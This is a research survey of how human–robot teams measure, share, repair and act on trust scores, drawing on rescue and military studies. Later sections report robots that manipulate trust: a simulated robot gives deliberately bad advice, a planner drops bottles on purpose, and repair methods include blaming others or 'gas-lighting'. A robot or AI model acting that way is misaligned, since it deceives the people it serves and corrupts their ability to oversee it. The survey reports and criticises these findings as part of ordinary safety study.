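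People who understand the score can exploit it. In a system like Ali and colleagues', someone who dislikes a task could fail at it once, early on, and the robot would give it to somebody else from then on. A robot that allocates work by stated willingness is even easier to manipulate, because people only have to claim to dislike the worst jobs, leaving more of them to honest teammates. Letting the team see and change the plan offers some protection, since colleagues will usually notice who always avoids those jobs.

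It is hard to tell whether a robot scores people fairly, because nobody can check a person's trustworthiness directly. Centeio Jorge suggests comparing the team performance of a robot that uses a trust model with that of a simple baseline, such as a robot that trusts everyone equally for every task. This would show whether the scores are useful but not whether they are fair, because a team can do better overall even if its robot wrongly sidelines one member. To test fairness, experimenters would have to give people some of the tasks that the robot predicted they would fail, and count how often they succeeded.

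## What makes a trust score readable by people and usable by robots

People can only dispute a robot's score if they know what it refers to. Webb and Hunt want models of trust that are "mutually intelligible" to humans and robots as far as possible, because teammates who can't follow one another's decisions are more likely to seem unreliable. That aim implies four tests for a shared metric:

- **Inputs:** can both people and robots observe what goes into it?
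- **Meaning:** does a value mean the same thing whoever holds it?
- **Reasons:** can a person see why it changed?
- **Use:** can a robot compute it in time and choose an action from it?

A metric that passes the first test in principle can still fail it in the field if the person has too little time to read the data. The searcher and the rover may both have access to the mission log, but the rover can process 400 entries before its next move, while the searcher has a tablet in one hand and perhaps ten seconds to look at it.

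### Two different 0.7s

Suppose a searcher rates her trust in a rover at 7 out of 10, and the rover's trust in her is a 0.7 probability that she will complete a task. Dividing her rating by ten also gives 0.7, but it doesn't turn the rating into a probability. A log of her tasks could show that the rover's estimate was too low, but no log could show that her rating was wrong, because she never said what it measured.

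Two trust questionnaires can measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* used Schaefer's scale, which mostly covers how people judge the robot's performance, and a second questionnaire about how the interaction felt, with items such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A searcher could feel uneasy around a rover that she considers very reliable.

A single number can also hide the reason for concern. A teammate with 0.95 for capability, 0.90 for predictability and 0.25 for integrity averages 0.70, and so does one with 0.70 for all three. The coordinator might let the first one move rubble under supervision but wouldn't rely on its report that a room is empty. Using the lowest value instead of the average would give a warning, but the coordinator would need all three scores to tell whether 0.25 meant a weak camera or a habit of ignoring calls.

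People and robots may also earn the same score in different ways. In their framework for designing teams, Centeio Jorge and colleagues accept that different qualities may make a person and a machine trustworthy for the same task. They still assess both under the same headings so that a designer can compare them. This seems a sensible compromise, even if the evidence under each heading differs.

### Putting both scores on one scale

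One way to give the numbers a common meaning is to tie both to the chance of delegating a named task. The searcher could answer "If there were ten low tags in this smoky corridor, how many would you leave to the rover?", and the rover could calculate how many of ten similar tasks it would leave to her. Both answers would then refer to delegated tasks, which the team can count.

A team could also convert ratings that people already give. If searchers who rated a rover 5 out of 7 left the tag to it 60 times in 100, a 5 would become 0.60. This requires many past decisions, and a cautious person's 5 may not match a generous person's. The team would also have to collect the ratings in training, since Webb and Hunt rule out survey pop-ups on high-risk missions, though they see a use for them in experiments that calibrate less obtrusive measures.

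However, delegation depends on the stakes as well as on trust. Suppose the searcher and the rover each estimate that the other has a 70 per cent chance of reading a tag correctly. She thinks a wrong reading could kill someone, so she requires at least 83 per cent and leaves none of the ten tags to the rover. The rover's programmers set its limit at 50 per cent, so it leaves all ten to her. Their delegation scores are 0 and 1, although their estimates are identical. Other motives also affect delegation. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives the example of a worker who believes an agent is highly accurate but keeps the task because it is personally meaningful.

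It is therefore better to share two numbers, the expected chance of success and the chance of success the task requires. People can apparently work with the first. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 participants estimated how accurate a simulated AI was at grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. These estimates were the main influence on whether they accepted its output. Integrity needs a separate question, such as how many times out of ten the rover would stop to warn a teammate when doing so would use battery power.

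### Showing people how far a robot trusts them

Dumitrescu (2024), in *Communicating trust-based beliefs … using real-time visual explanations*, tested what happens when people can see a robot's trust in them change. Each of 46 participants played a search and rescue game of up to ten minutes with a virtual robot called RescueBot. Each pair had to find six victims and take them to safety. Some jobs, such as carrying the critically injured, needed both the person and the robot.

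RescueBot held separate beliefs about the person's competence and willingness for searching, clearing obstacles and rescuing victims. Each belief was a number that started at 0 and moved between −1 and 1 by set amounts as the person acted. When RescueBot distrusted someone, it did more of the work alone.

Half the participants saw two charts beside the game. A line showed RescueBot's overall trust over time, and pointing at it brought up the reason for a change, for example that the person had asked for help but wasn't there when RescueBot arrived. Bars showed competence, willingness and RescueBot's confidence in its own beliefs. The other half saw no charts, though Dumitrescu had told everyone that the robot was assessing them. The averages were:

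| Measure | With charts | Without charts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in RescueBot (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 3.51 | below 0.001 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 5) | 4.34 | 3.69 | 0.002 |
| Messages sent per minute | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.011 |
| Joint tasks done at RescueBot's suggestion | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.216 |

Dumitrescu reports no effect sizes, but the means and standard deviations imply large differences of about 1.5 standard deviations for trust and 1.0 for satisfaction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in trust is about 0.45 to 1.05 points.

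Some of that difference may have come from the laptops. Everyone who saw the charts used a MacBook, on which the game ran smoothly, while some of the others used slower Windows machines. The comparison may also overstate the charts' benefit, because being assessed by a robot without seeing the result could itself lower trust. Dumitrescu recruited the participants through personal contacts, and 38 of them had a background related to computer science.

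The analysis covers 44 people, because Dumitrescu removed an outlier from the group with charts and a random participant from the other group to keep the numbers equal. This probably matters little, because even if the outlier had given the lowest possible trust score, the average for the group with charts would still have been 4.12.

The charts only partly show the reasons for RescueBot's behavior. The line averaged six beliefs, but RescueBot acted on the two for the current task, competence and willingness, and both had to be high enough. Someone with 0.6 for searching, 0.6 for rescuing and −0.6 for obstacles would see a line at 0.2 and might wonder why RescueBot kept clearing stones alone. The bars showed competence and willingness separately but averaged each across tasks.

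RescueBot's confidence made its behaviour even harder to follow. At a confidence of 30 per cent, it acted on its own judgement only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise treated the person as trustworthy. That is reasonable when a robot has little evidence, but at that confidence RescueBot would usually treat a person with a low score as if the score were high.

### Trust, satisfaction and understanding

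Dumitrescu suggests that the charts may have made the system easier to understand, but the questionnaires can't confirm this. RescueBot ran the same program for both groups, so if 3.5 was about the right level of trust, the charts led people to trust it too much.

A more direct test would be to pause the game and ask participants what RescueBot will do next. People who understand the score should predict this better than people who can't see it. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues divide a person's understanding of a robot's message into perceiving it, comprehending it and projecting what will happen. Satisfaction can be high even if the projection is wrong. To test calibration, an experimenter would also have to make RescueBot more reliable for some participants than for others and check whether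 those participants trusted it more.

Other experiments suggest that higher trust can be misplaced. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 68 per cent of participants whose robot was attentive but performed poorly reported high trust in its competence or judgement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's correct recommendations but no better at rejecting its wrong ones. A reassuring chart could likewise help the searcher use a rover that works well without helping her notice when one performs poorly.

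*How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) compared five displays of RescueBot's trust with no display, using 120 participants. Trust averaged 3.66 without a display and between 4.09 and 4.24 with the four displays that gave reasons. The fifth, a bar chart without reasons, did not raise trust significantly. The paper combines student projects, including Dumitrescu's, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Another of those projects, *Communicating trust-based beliefs and decisions in human-AI teams* (Uleia, 2024), found that the bar chart increased satisfaction but not trust.

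People may value the explanations themselves, whether or not they mention trust. In *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork*, Guan gave all 40 participants explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only one group's explanations mentioned the agent's trust in the participant. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, but the Delft charts had appeared to produce a difference that large.

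The displays seemed to change how people behaved. RescueBot's belief in their competence ended at 0.66 on average without a display and at about 0.8 with three of the five displays, including the plain bar chart. Participants may have become better teammates or learned which actions RescueBot rewarded. For example, asking for help with an obstacle raised its trust, so a person could improve their score by pressing the button for help. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would need a measure of teamwork that doesn't feed into the score.

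The experiment showed little about how people react to distrust, because RescueBot's trust in participants was high in every condition. People could have reacted badly to some of its messages. One version told participants they had "lied" if they reported a critically injured victim who turned out not to be there, though they might have mixed up two rooms. They could reply only with set phrases, none of which let them explain. A robot's explanation of its trust in someone is much more useful if that person can correct it.

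### Robots that report on themselves

A robot can also tell people how well it is likely to perform. Norton and colleagues define proficiency self-assessment as a robot's ability to assess its own performance on a particular task in particular conditions, whether before, during or after the task. If a rover reports a 60 per cent chance of reading the next tag, the searcher can compare that figure with her own expectation and later check both against the result.

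People act on such reports. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), participants gave a robot more control when it reported good prospects for a task than when it reported bad ones, though some left it in automatic mode even after a poor report. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes an experiment in which supervisors who received two kinds of self-confidence report completed more runs with a simulated delivery robot. Their trust rose only slightly. The paper presents this as a sign of reasonable calibration, but it could equally mean that the reports hardly affected trust, so the extra runs are better evidence that the reports helped.

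*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) compared two image classifiers that were both right 80 per cent of the time. One used the probability it gave to its chosen label as its confidence. The other used a separate neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. Each participant worked with both classifiers on sets of 50 images and had five seconds per image to decide whether to help. Trust was about 40 per cent higher with the second classifier, and team performance was 5 per cent better.

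Some of that extra trust was deserved, because a machine that asks for help at the right moments is a better teammate even if its labels are no more accurate. It is harder to say whether 40 per cent was the right amount. The experiment also had only two rounds of eight people, all recruited at the laboratory that ran it.

Robots that handle objects can be overconfident in much the same way. Many newer ones use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found these models miscalibrated and proposed two corrections, one of which combines the model's confidence across several wordings of the same instruction. A robot can keep issuing confident actions after it has missed its grasp, because it learned to imitate movements and not to predict whether they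 would work (*CalVLA*, 2026).

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates success from how closely the robot's situation resembles successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task. The stage matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests failure after the lift. The method then uses the results of past attempts to convert this resemblance into a probability of success. With one of the two models tested, an estimate took about 65 milliseconds, compared with 713 for the method that rewords the instruction.

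Their results also show why calibration is not enough. A rover that reads 90 tags in 100 and reports "90 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports can't help the searcher decide which readings to check. Huang and colleagues included a predictor like this, which always gave the average success rate. Its calibration error was 0.017, compared with 0.062 for their own method. But it gave failed and successful attempts the same chance of success, so it couldn't distinguish them. Given one of each, their method gave the failed attempt the lower chance of success 88 per cent of the time.

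In simulations by Huang and colleagues, calling in an expert for the 10 per cent of attempts that looked riskiest raised the success rate from 88.7 to 94.7 per cent. Choosing attempts at random raised it only to 89.7 per cent. Calling in the expert for 30 per cent of attempts also raised it less, to 92.0 per cent. However, the researchers judged which attempts looked riskiest from recordings of complete attempts, which a robot on a mission would not have.

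The results from a real robot arm are less convincing. Huang and colleagues report Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the predicted chance and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The last column below gives the score for always predicting the task's actual success rate:

| Task | Successes | Brier score of the robot's estimates | Brier score of the success rate |
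|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The robot's estimates did no better than a single fixed number for each task, which gives little support to Huang and colleagues' view that the estimates remained informative outside simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because nobody knows the exact success rate in advance.

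A good estimate can confuse people if they don't know what it refers to. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), automated vehicles showed pedestrians the words "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence percentage. Low percentages led participants to question the vehicle's decisions, although the message described what it had detected. Twelve participants said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people can find precise indicators of uncertainty hard to interpret and act on.

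It would help if a trust score named the event it refers to and the cause of any doubt. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes a robot that is incapable from one that is physically able but unsure what it is looking at. If a rover's score is 60 per cent because of smoke, the searcher can bring a light or ask for a second reading, but if its lens is cracked, she needs another rover. It may also be better to report a track record that the searcher can check for herself, such as "six of the last ten tags in smoke". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' statements of confidence can mislead users, and proposes testing whether figures based on measured reliability calibrate trust better.

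### Comparing the metrics

The main kinds of metric do unevenly on the four tests:

| Metric | Inputs | Meaning | Reasons | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Only people have an attitude to report | Roughly shared between people | Only if someone asks | Too slow during a mission |
| Movement measures | A tracked robot can measure them; a person sees them only roughly | Unclear, since distance is the same in both directions | Poor, as a change can have many causes | Fast, but the right response is unclear |
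| Beta scores | Both can count results from a shared log | Shared if both count the same events for the same task | Good: a particular success or failure | Fast, but slow to reflect a change in ability |
| Belief networks | Mostly shared, though some inputs are inferences | Shared if the states and probabilities match | Good in a small network, harder in a large one | Good if someone can supply the probabilities |
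| Learned classifiers | Often need sensor data that people can't see | Depends on what they learned to predict | Poor without a separate explanation | Usually fast, but less reliable with new people |

Beta scores are best for measuring capability if the team keeps a separate count for each task. They are less suited to integrity, because the team must first agree on what counts as a failure. A small belief network can account for causes of failure such as a broken radio, but somebody must choose and explain more numbers.

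Learned models can be more accurate but are harder to read. The classifier experiment used a neural network to predict people's trust from the machine's results, its confidence and whether people had followed its requests for help. The predictions were typically off by about 1.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The task probably made prediction easier than usual, since participants saw their previous and average ratings each time and so had little reason to change their ratings abruptly. A machine can use the prediction to decide whether to ask for help, but a searcher told that her predicted trust was 62 would not know what to do about it.

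Extra accuracy matters only if it changes a decision. If a task requires a trust score of 0.70, a classifier's 0.82 and a Beta score's 0.76 lead to the same action. A team could run both methods on the records of old missions and count how often they would have led to different decisions. If the decisions differ on 3 tasks in 100, the team loses very little by using the more readable Beta score. If they differ on 20 and the classifier is usually right, the team might use the classifier with a simplified explanation instead. That explanation may not match the real cause of the score, however, and a person who acts on it would then fix the wrong thing.

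A model can be readable without describing how people think. Hunt and colleagues want people and robots to update similar belief networks so that each can infer the other's choices, but they don't assume that people reason the way a belief network does.

They are right to be cautious. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that participants changed their beliefs in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but only about half as far. Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. If someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the other.

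Suppose a rover has read five of ten tags correctly, and the searcher and a second rover both put its chance of success at 0.50. It then reads nine of the next ten correctly. The second rover's count is now 14 out of 20, or 0.70, while a searcher who changed her estimate by half as much would be at 0.60. Both are estimating the same chance from the same events, so they share a metric even though their values differ. The second rover should use her 0.60 to predict whether she will send for a second reading, but give her the count to show her what the record supports.

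## Acting on trust scores during a mission

A trust score affects a mission only when somebody compares it with the level of trust the next task requires. Hunt and colleagues call their approach satisficing trust, using the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. The team tries to keep trust at or above the requirement but does not try to push it higher. Webb and Hunt stress that the requirement also changes. If a rover moves from an empty corridor to a room with an injured person in it, the searcher may trust it exactly as much as she did ten minutes ago, but that may no longer be enough.

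Suppose the team has scored a rover on driving slowly round a room, which is part of both of these jobs:

| | Rover's score | Needed to map an empty room | Needed to work near a casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Predictability | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Integrity | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The rover's integrity score is low because it twice saved its battery by skipping scans that teammates needed. This hardly matters in the empty room, where the worst result is a gap in the map. Near the casualty, the rover might leave to recharge while a medic is working by its lamp. It meets all three requirements for the empty room but misses the integrity requirement for the casualty, and a team that compared only the average scores would have sent it to the casualty anyway.

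A score based on less evidence usually has a wider plausible range, so for dangerous work it is safer to compare the requirement with the bottom of that range.

Webb and Hunt similarly say that a slow rover mapping an empty building might have full autonomy, while an unreliable drone near civilians should not. Their example changes both the machine and the setting, so it doesn't cover the harder case of a reliable drone near civilians. They would probably still want a person in charge there, because they think some morally sensitive situations require more trust than any robot can earn.

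### The ladder of trust

If a rover falls short, the team can give the job to another member. Engineers have long divided work using lists of what people do better and what machines do better. Baber and colleagues want the division to change during a mission as members move up or down a "ladder of trust". If the others don't trust the most suitable member enough, the job may go to the next most suitable, as long as that member is also likely to stay within moral, ethical and legal limits.

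In the maze simulation, for example, a leader, a collector, a gate-user and a neutral agent look for the shortest way out. A red square is a token to the collector but a trap to the others, so a teammate who sees the collector heading for one may think the collector is making a mistake. The collector could explain, but it would have to give up a move to do so, because an agent can either move or send a message in each turn.

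For ability to help teammates, the neutral agent scores 3, the collector 1 and the other two 0. Suppose the leader is trapped and the rescue requires trust of 0.5. If the others trust the neutral agent at 0.4 and the collector at 0.6, the collector gets the job, although it can do only part of the rescue without support. For ability to gather tokens, the collector scores 3 and everyone else 0, so if the team doesn't choose the collector, nobody can do the job.

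The rule may also count ability twice. A weak camera makes a rover less suitable and lowers trust in it, because trust includes capability. It would be cleaner to rank members by capability and apply the trust requirement only to what the ranking leaves out, mainly integrity. As with capability matching, an unlucky early result could also make a member keep losing jobs.

Baber and colleagues report that a composite measure of trust "moves up and down" in the simulation, in line with the ladder's assumption. But they give no trust values or formula for combining the three elements. They also do not compare the team with one that ignores trust, so the simulation illustrates the rule without testing whether it helps.

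### Before, during and after a mission

Webb and Hunt treat reassignment as part of a longer process of managing trust. Before a routine mission, the human members fill in a short trust survey and learn how the robot makes decisions and where it is likely to fail. The team also agrees a concept of operations, which sets out who controls the robot in which conditions, when the robot must report uncertainty and who is responsible for its actions. Strangers who meet at an emergency will have little time for any of this, so Webb and Hunt suggest that fields such as the emergency services standardise their approach in advance.

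During the mission, the team repeats four steps:

1. Measure signs of trust, such as delegation and distance.
2. Use them to update each robot's trust-in and trust-out networks.
3. Compare the estimates with what the coming tasks require.
4. Act if trust is too low or likely to become so.

A robot might try to repair a person's trust if its trust-in estimate falls, and might monitor a teammate more closely if its trust-out estimate for that teammate falls. People may sometimes have to win back a robot's trust too.

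Afterwards, the team reviews its logs and trust estimates, and simulates what would have happened if it had acted differently. The simulation is not a fully independent check, because predicting how the searcher would have reacted to an apology requires a model of her trust, which is itself under review.

Webb and Hunt report no test of the whole process, and the movement measure has been tested only in the small Bristol trial. To support briefing people in advance, they cite an experiment in which information about a chatbot changed how trustworthy people found it, but that result may not apply to rovers. The paired networks and the review afterwards are still only proposals. Other researchers have tested trust thresholds and ways of repairing trust, but not as parts of this process.

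### Repairing trust

In Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, the robot refused a call and then went back to cooperating. By the end, trust averaged 7.89 out of 10 among players who had been told why the robot refused and 6.21 among those who had not (p = 0.03). Trust had risen from its lowest point by about 3.2 points with the explanation and 2.0 without it, so the robot's later cooperation probably did more to restore trust than the explanation did.

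Whether the team needed the explanation depends on how much trust the remaining fires required. By the end, both groups' averages were high enough to meet a requirement of 6, but only the informed group's was high enough to meet a requirement of 7. Neither average was high enough just after the refusal, when a real firefighter might have needed the robot most.

The questionnaires from before and after the game are weaker evidence. Scores on Schaefer's scale fell by 6.4 points among players who weren't given the reason and by 5.8 points among those who were. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are too similar to show much benefit from explaining. Ratings of the robot's integrity and teamwork, though, rose among players who got the reason and fell among the others. Players also had to use the robot for some fires, so the results cannot show whether they would have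 chosen to rely on it again.

How well an explanation repairs trust also depends on the reason it gives. In an experiment described in *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), people encountered a hazard, and their partner then said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the error repaired every dimension of trustworthiness, while explaining the choice repaired only perceived ability, not benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners. The firefighting robot also explained a choice, but it had chosen to help somebody escape, which most players would approve of. An honest explanation would probably repair less trust in a rover that had skipped a scan to save its battery.

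Giving people control over the outcome may build trust more than giving them an explanation. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) studied conflicts between people and a robot over how to do a task. Giving users more control increased trust, but the robot's explanations had no significant effect. On other ways to repair trust, *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation, whether the robot had failed in competence or integrity. Webb and Hunt conclude from earlier reviews that no repair method is consistently best.

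### Lowering trust or lowering the requirement

Sometimes trust is too high. If a searcher has seen a rover read 95 of 100 tags in clear air, she should lower her trust in it before it enters smoke. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) calls lowering trust in this way "trust dampening". The methods it describes include warning people about limitations, admitting low confidence and asking for help.

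A robot that fails without warning has to repair trust afterwards, while one that warns of a failure that doesn't happen may gradually reduce trust for no good reason. Reporting a chance of success instead of predicting failure would avoid many false warnings.

If trust can't rise in time and nobody else can do the job, the team can use variable autonomy to lower the trust the job requires. In the earlier example, the coordinator could steer the rover near the casualty. The rover would no longer decide whether to stay, so the job might require an integrity score of only 0.50, which the rover meets. But the team would then depend on the coordinator's driving and on the radio, and an outage like the one in the Bristol search would leave the rover without a driver.

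*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) tested switching between remote control and autonomous navigation in tasks inspired by disaster response. Operators who could switch whenever they liked navigated better than those limited to remote control. In simulation, results improved further when software could also switch. Operators then had a lower workload and did better at a second task, mentally rotating 3D objects. The software used a measure of task performance to decide when to switch, so these results support variable autonomy but are not evidence for using trust scores to trigger it.

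### Robots that plan around trust

Direct evidence for acting on trust comes from robots that include it in their plans. In an early example, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm cleared a table while a person watched and could step in. The robot used a partially observable Markov decision process, a method of planning when something important is hidden, in this case the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. It kept a probability for each level, updated it during the task and chose the actions with the highest expected total reward. The researchers used data from 222 people to learn how trust changes and how it affects people's decisions to step in.

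The team earned nothing for an object if the person stepped in. Otherwise the rewards were as follows, and they imply a trust requirement for each object:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 75% |

A robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first because it was worth the most, and people often stopped it. The trust-aware robot started with the three bottles to build trust. In an online experiment with 201 people, this reduced interventions by 54 per cent for the can and 31 per cent for the glass. In an experiment with 20 people and a real robot arm, interventions fell by 100 per cent for the can and 71 per cent for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both experiments.

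Average trust developed similarly with both robots, so the benefit came mainly from saving the risky objects until people trusted the robot enough. Because the robot never failed in these experiments, every intervention was unnecessary. A fixed rule of taking the safest objects first might have worked just as well without any estimate of trust, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

The researchers also simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90 per cent of the time. Letting it try would lose 7.8 points on average, so the person needed to step in. When they also cut the value of a bottle to 0.3, the robot's best plan was to try the can first to see how much the person trusted it. If the person did not step in, the robot dropped the bottles on purpose to make an intervention at the glass more likely. This plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust.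 Maximising trust can therefore reduce performance, but dropping bottles on purpose is a worse way to warn the person than saying "I will probably drop the glass", which this arm could not do.

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studies a robot that can ask its human supervisor for help. In a simulation, the robot collected objects from shelves, earning 3 points for a success and losing 4 for a failure. The team earned 1 point if the robot asked the supervisor to collect the object and none if the supervisor interrupted the robot. The best policy was never to ask for help with easy objects, and to ask for help with hard ones unless the probability that the supervisor's trust was high exceeded about 0.73.

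The expected points for each option explain this threshold. The robot succeeded with 75 per cent of hard objects, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4, or 1.25 points. Supervisors let it continue 94 per cent of the time when their trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low, which reduced the value of an attempt to about 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. Asking was worth 1 point. Counting only the object in front of the robot, the two options are equally good when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. If a failure lost 5 points instead of 4, an uninterrupted attempt would be worth only 1 point, and asking would be better at any level of trust.

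In a test with 18 people, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The study's model predicts a smaller benefit. For a robot that never asked for help, it implies an average score of about 79 if trust stayed high and 65 if it stayed low. Because the robot's failures were random, luck may explain some of the 15-point difference. Asking for help with hard objects also seemed to restore trust, but the evidence is weak because the estimated chance of low trust becoming high was 13 per cent, with a standard error of 17 percentage points.

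Related systems use trust estimates for other decisions. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), a machine changes how much information it gives based on estimates of the person's trust and workload. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) adapts requests for help when the supervisor has a second task. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes apologies, promises, explanations and denials in its model of how trust changes.

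### Raising the score without improving the robot

A robot that can estimate trust can also learn to manipulate it. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scanned sites for threats and advised a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. In one version, the robot assumed that a person with low trust would ignore its advice, so it had no reason to mislead them. In another, it assumed that the person would do the opposite of what it advised, so once trust was low, its best plan was to give bad advice and keep trust low.

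Adding a reward for gaining trust mostly corrected this behaviour. The reward hardly affected the mission score when trust started high, but when trust started low, the average score in one setting fell from −768 to −833. The robot could still give misleading advice at the last site, because there was no later site where it could benefit from being trusted. The simulation involved no people, so it doesn't show whether real searchers would respond to a robot this way.

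*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a related risk. People often assume that a robot's actions are the best ones for its objective, and a robot that accounts for this can exploit their trust to pursue that objective more efficiently. The reported behaviour is fairly benign, since the robot communicated more through its actions and people became more involved.

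Some methods of repairing trust are dishonest. De Visser and colleagues' list includes blaming someone else and "gas-lighting", which means stating that no error occurred. Software that selected a method only by how much trust it restored might choose one of these.

A robot could also raise its trust-in estimate without changing anyone's trust. Webb and Hunt suggest that physical closeness may be a sign of trust and may also help rebuild it. If a rover followed the searcher, the distance between them would shrink and the estimate would rise, even if she found the rover a nuisance.

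To prevent this, a team could allow only truthful attempts to repair trust and judge them by whether they bring trust closer to the robot's actual record. If a rover succeeds 60 per cent of the time, an apology that raises trust from 0.60 to 0.80 makes that trust less accurate.

### Control that swings back and forth

Suppose a rover may drive itself while its score is at least 0.70, and it has succeeded in 14 of 20 tasks. One failure reduces its score to 0.67, so the coordinator takes over. If tasks done under the coordinator's control count towards the score, three successes raise it to 0.71 and the rover drives itself again until its next failure. If they don't count, the rover cannot recover its score.

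Separate limits for losing and regaining control would reduce the swings. If the coordinator took over when the trust score fell below 0.65 and handed control back when it reached 0.75, the rover would lose control only after two failures in a row. It would then need ten successes in a row to regain control, preferably in rooms where a mistake would do little harm.

This would not settle a real disagreement about who should drive. When Chiou and colleagues tried their switching software on a physical robot, the software conflicted with the operator over control. Letting the operator's choice stand for a fixed time might help in that case.

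Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, instead give every switch a cost. They criticise existing methods, including trust thresholds, for lacking a principled rule for when to switch. In their model, a person should try to take over from the robot if

expected saving × chance that the person follows through > cost of taking over

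Suppose human control would save 4 points and trying to take over carries a penalty of 2. If the supervisor has an 80 per cent chance of following through, the expected saving is 3.2 points, so trying is worthwhile. At 20 per cent, the expected saving is only 0.8 points, which is less than the penalty. If the robot also requests the handover, which adds a penalty of 1, the change is certain and saves 4 points for a total penalty of 3. The robot's request is therefore most useful when the supervisor is unlikely to step in.

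The method kept a simulated drone at the right height better than constant human control or constant autonomy did, but the human was simulated too. Trust, workload and the importance of the task all influence the chance of following through, but Banik and Hovakimyan do not model these influences separately. They leave matching that chance to real operators for future work.

### Choosing the thresholds

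Webb and Hunt want a team's plan to specify when autonomy changes, with measurable thresholds if the system itself makes the change, but do not propose trust thresholds. Mangalindan and colleagues show how to calculate a threshold from rewards and observed behaviour. The threshold can be sensitive to the rewards chosen. In their result, one extra penalty point for a failure would change the robot's policy completely. A team should therefore recalculate its thresholds with a range of plausible penalties and check whether its decisions change.

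Integrity thresholds are harder to justify. Teams can use logs to measure how often a rover misreads tags, but probably not how often a rover with an integrity score of 0.70 abandons a casualty, because they would rarely deploy a rover with that score. The 0.85 threshold in the example at the start of this section is therefore a judgement about acceptable risk. The team should record who set it, and that person should be able to change it during the mission.

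## Uses in defence and security

Military testers measure trust to help judge a system before units receive it, and instructors measure it to teach people when to rely on the system. A commander could also use trust measurements to direct a team during a mission. A tester can average thirty operators' answers a week after a trial, while an instructor needs to know whether a particular pilot trusts the aircraft too much. A team on a mission needs a value for each pair of members within seconds, in a form that a robot can act on. Nearly all published military measurements concern people's trust in machines, and most are used for testing or training.

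### Judging a system in tests

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) separates trustworthiness from trust for the people who test military AI. Testers measure a drone's trustworthiness when they check whether it finds the right target, and operators' trust when they ask whether operators would send it. The distinction matters because a low trust score may mean that operators need better training or a clearer display rather than a better drone.

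The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a questionnaire from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. Four of its nine items cover how well the respondent understands the system, and five cover how well the system performs. TOAST is shorter than older trust questionnaires such as Jian, Bisantz and Drury's, and its developers tested it on people with military ties. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) overlooks those older questionnaires when it says that until recently researchers could learn about trust only by watching whether people relied on a system.

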